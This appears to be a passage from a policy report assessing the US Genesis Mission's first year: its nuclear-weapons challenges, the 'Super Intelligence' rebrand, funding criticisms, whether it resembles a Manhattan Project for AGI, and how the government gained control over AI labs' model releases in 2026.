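The department does not appear to have published the annual report, which was due on 24 November. Wright may still have sent it to the president on time, but outsiders have to judge the first year from press releases and interviews.

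### Nuclear weapons and national security

Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the 26 challenges as concerning nuclear weapons and national security. Three are mainly defensive: detecting and responding to a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that someone is moving it illicitly.

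The other four support the department's own nuclear work. AI would search decades of test results and handwritten notes, schedule and steer experiments, and help with safety paperwork at hazardous sites. It would also speed up the handover from the teams that design weapons to those that make them. IFP's list includes another challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", so seven may be an undercount.

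The mission's military work grew in July, when the list of challenges expanded to 33. In one of the new challenges, the Defense Department and the NNSA will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

None of this puts AI in charge of launching weapons. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that, and that AI is "just another way of doing computers". He worries more that officials will treat AI as an oracle when working out whether an attack has happened. That is a risk for the attack-detection challenge, where a confident wrong answer could do far more harm than one in a safety form.

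Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI told the magazine that much of the civilian research also has military uses. A particle accelerator, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon. He suggested spending some of the mission's resources on cybersecurity and on countermeasures against dangerous discoveries.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Gil, who had spoken in July of bringing "AI and science" together, was talking about "Super Intelligence for science" by October.

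Trump's September order uses the existing legal definition of AI for "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

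The change makes official statements easy to misread, because the two-word label for any AI looks almost the same as *superintelligence*. Even the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) mixes them up, using the two-word form in most places but "superintelligence-enabled science" in a heading. The October awards also include projects with "AI" in their names.

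The September definition matters most for reading the government's website SI.gov. Its home page, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." It calls Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. Under the September definition, the race is in AI generally, though out of context it sounds like the race to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner predicted. The page says the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem", which is closer to a contest over market share and technical standards. Trump explained the name by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super".

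### Is it good science policy?

The most common criticism is that the administration is promoting AI for science while cutting support for science. Its 2027 budget request would reduce NSF's funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but told Liu he worried about this cut because NSF had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, made a similar point in December 2025 about cancelled grants and dismissed scientists at the Department of Energy itself.

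NSF replied that its work and the department's are complementary and that their leaders coordinate. Kratsios told Congress in July that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Neither reply addresses the amounts. The proposed cut is $4.8 billion in one year, nearly as much as the total in the Genesis announcement, which covers several years and includes NSF money. Congress sets NSF's budget, however, and may refuse the cut.

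Another complaint is that Genesis takes money from the department's other research, as CSIS had expected. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. IFP found that most of the award money came from the department's regular budget, which leaves less for other work. But many of the challenges continue earlier work, so some of the funded scientists might have received the money anyway.

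The sums are also fairly small so far. The December, July and October awards total about $730 million, or 9 per cent of one year's budget for the department's Office of Science, and the larger awards are spread over three years. The awards could still badly hurt a small field if most of the money came from that field's funding.

IFP mainly criticizes the mission for having too many priorities. IFP wants the department to choose a few challenges with measurable results and decide whether to prioritize those challenges or the Platform. The call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

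The administration has instead added challenges and agencies. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, defended the expansion by saying that many agencies' work on health and biotechnology overlaps. Gil has also set a few headline goals, which, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), include quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. These are easier to check than "double the productivity of science", but they don't help a programme manager decide which of the 33 challenges to drop. Dropping any would be politically awkward because each laboratory has members of Congress who want it to get some of the funding.

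### Writing the mission into law

Gil told Axios in June 2026 (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*) that for the mission to last, Congress had to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the programme. He said he was talking to members of both parties in both chambers. The GENESIS Act, introduced in December 2025, would establish the programme in law but would not increase research spending, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

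IFP recommends that Congress get specific goals and a spending plan from the department before providing the extra money, and then require regular progress reports.

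## Whether the Genesis Mission is a Manhattan Project for AI

The Genesis Mission differs from the Manhattan Project in its goal, its scale and its power over companies. It is also not the race to AGI that Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission described. The US government did gain power over the leading AI companies in 2026, but through the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, not through Genesis.

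### The case that Genesis is a race to AGI

Tom Meuser stated this view most plainly in a letter to the *Sun Journal*, calling the mission a Manhattan Project for "U.S. dominance" in AI and AGI. CAFE similarly wrote that the mission "assumes" a contest with China to build the most powerful AI, "the so-called race to AGI". Neither cites any passage about AGI from the order, which contains none.

CAFE also thinks this is the wrong race, because China is concentrating on robots, rare earths and free AI models. By its count, China had deployed over 295,000 industrial robots by 2024, against about 50,000 in the United States.

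The headline of Malmgren (2026), *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, also suggests a race to build AGI, but the article predicts a scientific revolution. Pippa Malmgren thinks Trump and his science adviser, Kratsios, want to take control of science away from its bureaucracy.

The Department of Energy provides better evidence. In July 2025, four months before the order, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) noted that the department had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Those statements were about AI in general, not AI for science. On the day of the order, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, wrote to the national laboratories that China was their "most formidable competitor and adversary" and that "this is a race we must and will win". In the letter, which Big Think quotes at length, Gil discusses AI, quantum computing, fusion and biotechnology, but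 he doesn't describe a race to AGI.

Few works connect Genesis to Aschenbrenner or the Commission by name. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts, is an exception. It finds that Genesis brought the rhetoric he predicted but not the institutions: AI companies didn't merge, Congress didn't appropriate trillions, and democracies didn't form a coalition. His technical forecasts were much more accurate. For example, he expected AI to master a graduate-level science test within a generation or two of models, and the best score rose from 60 to 94 per cent in about two years. The scorecard calls its political verdict provisional because some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later.

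### The case against

Zhang Zhipeng argues in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (*South China Morning Post*, 2025) that the American state has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". During the war, he says, it seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas now it has to negotiate for companies' data and buy technology it doesn't control. This is right about the most capable AI models, which belong to companies. But the government still owns the national laboratories, their supercomputers and decades of experimental data, and companies joined the mission partly to get access to them.

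Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argues more broadly that the Manhattan Project could succeed by concentrating resources on a few physics and engineering problems, whereas AI advances through constant work on data, algorithms and chips in many places at once. Li also argues that talent and ideas move too freely for any country to monopolise AI. As evidence, Li cites the great progress Chinese developers made despite American restrictions on chips.

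Aschenbrenner could accept that evidence and reply that ideas spread freely because companies guard them badly, a problem his Project was supposed to fix. Li's argument works better against a claim that Genesis could give America a monopoly, because Genesis has no power to stop private AI research from spreading.

IFP objects to the comparison because the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26", and recommends that the department cut its list to a few goals. Genesis still wouldn't be an AGI programme if the department did so.

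### Comparing the four programmes

| | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | An atomic bomb | Superintelligence before China | AGI before China | Faster science, across 33 challenges |
| **Money** | Nearly $2 billion at the time | Trillions of dollars | No sum given | "More than $5 billion" in federal commitments |
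| **Command** | An Army general | The government's national-security chain of command | Left to the executive branch | The energy secretary |
| **Control of private labs** | Contractors worked to the Army's plan | Leading AI companies merge into it | Multiyear contracts | Voluntary agreements |
| **Secrecy** | Hidden from most of Congress | Core researchers at a secure site | Not specified | Mostly public, with some weapons work |
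| **Legal basis** | Wartime funds for the War Department | New money from Congress | New law and money from Congress | An executive order and existing funds |

The Genesis Mission differs most clearly from a Manhattan Project for AI in its goal. Its targets are separate from building AGI, and either could be achieved without the other.

Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project more closely in its command structure. A single department runs it under a named director, Gil, and some of its laboratories descend from the wartime project. But Gil has to work with about 20 agencies that have their own missions and budgets, whereas General Groves commanded an organisation with one job.

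On control of private labs, Genesis is closer to the Commission's proposal than to Aschenbrenner's, because it too relies on agreements with companies that stay independent. But the Commission wanted to pay companies to reach AGI, while Genesis asks them for models, computing time and expertise that scientists can use.

Genesis is also far more open than the Manhattan Project, whose very existence was secret. The department has said too little about spending, but it publishes its challenges and names the winners of its awards.

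Genesis compares less favorably with the Manhattan Project on legal grounds. The wartime government hid the bomb's cost in War Department appropriations, as CAFE points out, but it did so during a declared war. Trump launched Genesis in peacetime without asking Congress first, although Congress still controls how much new money the mission gets.

A prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, uses a stricter test based on Aschenbrenner's description. Genesis meets none of its three conditions: that the government move at least 200 AGI researchers to a secure location, run the project mainly for national security, and build a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

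### How the money compares

Arden Berg and Anson Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the Manhattan Project's peak cost, 0.4 per cent of GDP, at about $122 billion a year today. Genesis comes nowhere near it, even on generous assumptions:

| Genesis money | Amount | Share of $122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All federal commitments, if agencies spent them in one year | $5 billion | 4.1% |
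| The same commitments, spread over three years | $1.7 billion a year | 1.4% |
| The 2027 request for a new AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 1.0% |
| Research awards so far, if spent in one year | $0.73 billion | 0.6% |

The three-year period is only an illustration, because the White House gave no single period for the $5 billion. Much of that money isn't new.

Genesis looks bigger if costs are adjusted only for inflation. The Manhattan Project then cost about $28 billion by the price index used earlier, or $36 billion according to Reuters figures in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026), and the $5 billion for Genesis is 14 to 18 per cent of that total. But the American economy is much larger now, so the same sum represents a much smaller national effort. Share of GDP is therefore the better measure for a programme presented as matching the Manhattan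 Project's "urgency and ambition".

Private spending is much larger. In his letter, Gil puts planned American investment in computing and data centres at more than $2 trillion over five years. He seems to have been describing investment across the country, most of it private, but Big Think treats the figure as the mission's price and objects that the department's entire budget would cover only about an eighth of it. At $400 billion a year, the investment would take up more than three times the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project did at its peak. An AI effort on that scale therefore exists, but companies are paying for it and deciding what to build.

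Berg and Ho estimate what could happen if the government took charge of that effort. Their "AI Manhattan Project" has three features: the government starts it, private AI resources come under one organisation, and spending on computing reaches roughly the same share of GDP as spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. The government started Genesis, but Genesis lacks the other two features.

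They measure the result in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to train a model. They assume the government spends Apollo's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year, for three years. They also assume that a fifth of the money goes to costs other than hardware and that chip performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year. If the project then ran all its chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

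Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. As a check, they add up the chips that American organisations would probably own anyway, which come to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Running the chips would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, but they think the government could supply it by giving the project priority over other users.

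The two supercomputers that Nvidia is building with the department at Argonne will have 110,000 chips between them. Even if each chip matched four H100s, the total would be under 2 per cent of Berg and Ho's 27 million.

Their estimate assumes strong political support and plenty of money, and they list reasons it might be too high. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. But they find that pooling existing chips alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The government could therefore speed up AI considerably by taking control of companies' computers, without matching the Manhattan Project's budget, though Trump's order doesn't give the Department of Energy the power to do that.

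### Government control by other routes

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government can own a company, force it to supply the military, or decide when it may release a product. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to compel supply to the military and exercised something close to control over product releases.

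In February, during a dispute over military uses of AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, give the military unfettered access to its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If the company refused, he threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. He said he could use the law to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs.

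It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act allows this. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) says the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could favor either side. The Act is also a fairly ordinary tool, which the government used over 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The administration pursued the supply-chain designation instead, and was still fighting for it in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

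The administration went further in June, after Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos with powerful hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the company said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private model.

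The legal basis was weak too. The Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a "strained fit" for withdrawing a model from use. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

OpenAI was next, limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The company said this kind of access process should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch in July.

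On paper, all of this is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for companies to share advanced models with the government before release, and it explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that a company can't freely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center has long opposed Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

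Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing unless a law authorized it. That may be true of a formal licence, but courts have nothing to block if companies comply with informal requests.

These events fit part of Aschenbrenner's prediction. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that officials ignored the physicist Leo Szilard's warnings about an atomic bomb until experiments convinced most scientists that one was possible. He expected impressive AI results to change minds in the same way, and Mythos led an administration that disliked regulation to control releases.

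But controlling a release is different from running a company's research. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose what to build, own their models and compete with each other. The controls may even slow them down, and RANE warns that the controls could hand Chinese companies a victory, which is the opposite of what the race proposals were meant to do.

Government ownership of AI companies has not gone beyond proposals. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to administration officials. Senator Bernie Sanders had his own plan for public stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, according to Fortune. In March, Altman had said that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism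 reported.

*What Happens If America Nationalizes AI*, by Wong and Shroff, uses the term "soft nationalization" for government influence through board appointments, military contracts and officials placed inside AI companies. It notes that a full takeover would face constitutional obstacles, including the duty to compensate owners. Compensation would be extremely expensive for companies this valuable, so influence without ownership seems much more likely. None of these methods depends on Genesis. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with the mission in 2025, but the administration used other powers when it wanted to control their models.

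### The argument over the words

Critics of the Manhattan Project comparison worry that it makes extraordinary measures seem reasonable. CAFE questions whether the country is "actually at war" and describes the situation as an economic and technological competition. In its view, wartime language lets officials bypass Congress and makes anyone who asks questions look naive.

Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected to the phrase before the order, after the Department of Energy used it on social media. The article argues that secrecy breeds fear and that the original project led to a nuclear arms race. It also notes that Germany had already abandoned its own bomb effort by the time the American project was well under way. This is a useful warning for anyone sure that China is racing to AGI, although the Americans couldn't have known they were ahead.

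Gil defends the comparison on the grounds that it conveys urgency. He wrote that the threat of war gave the original project "the winning combination of context and urgency", and he wanted the laboratories to work as if their lives depended on it. At laboratories such as Los Alamos, the comparison is more than a slogan because it fits their history. But Gil partly concedes the critics' point by substituting competition with China for the war.

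Describing AI as a race does affect AI policy more broadly. In September 2026, when leading AI companies were asking for help to slow down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership as a national-security imperative lets officials call any slowdown dangerous. Bessent's remarks support that argument, but they don't show that comparing Genesis to the Manhattan Project caused his view, which he could easily have held without the comparison.

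There is little evidence of how China responded to Genesis, and no public evidence that its government changed course in response. The best evidence available is Li's article, published about two weeks after the order. Li thought the mission was clearly aimed at China but dismissed the Manhattan Project label as "little more than a political rallying point". Li expected budget cuts, power shortages and squabbling between agencies and companies to hold the mission back, and didn't call for a Chinese equivalent. One scholar's article can't show what Chinese leaders think, and a government that did decide to race might well keep that decision secret.
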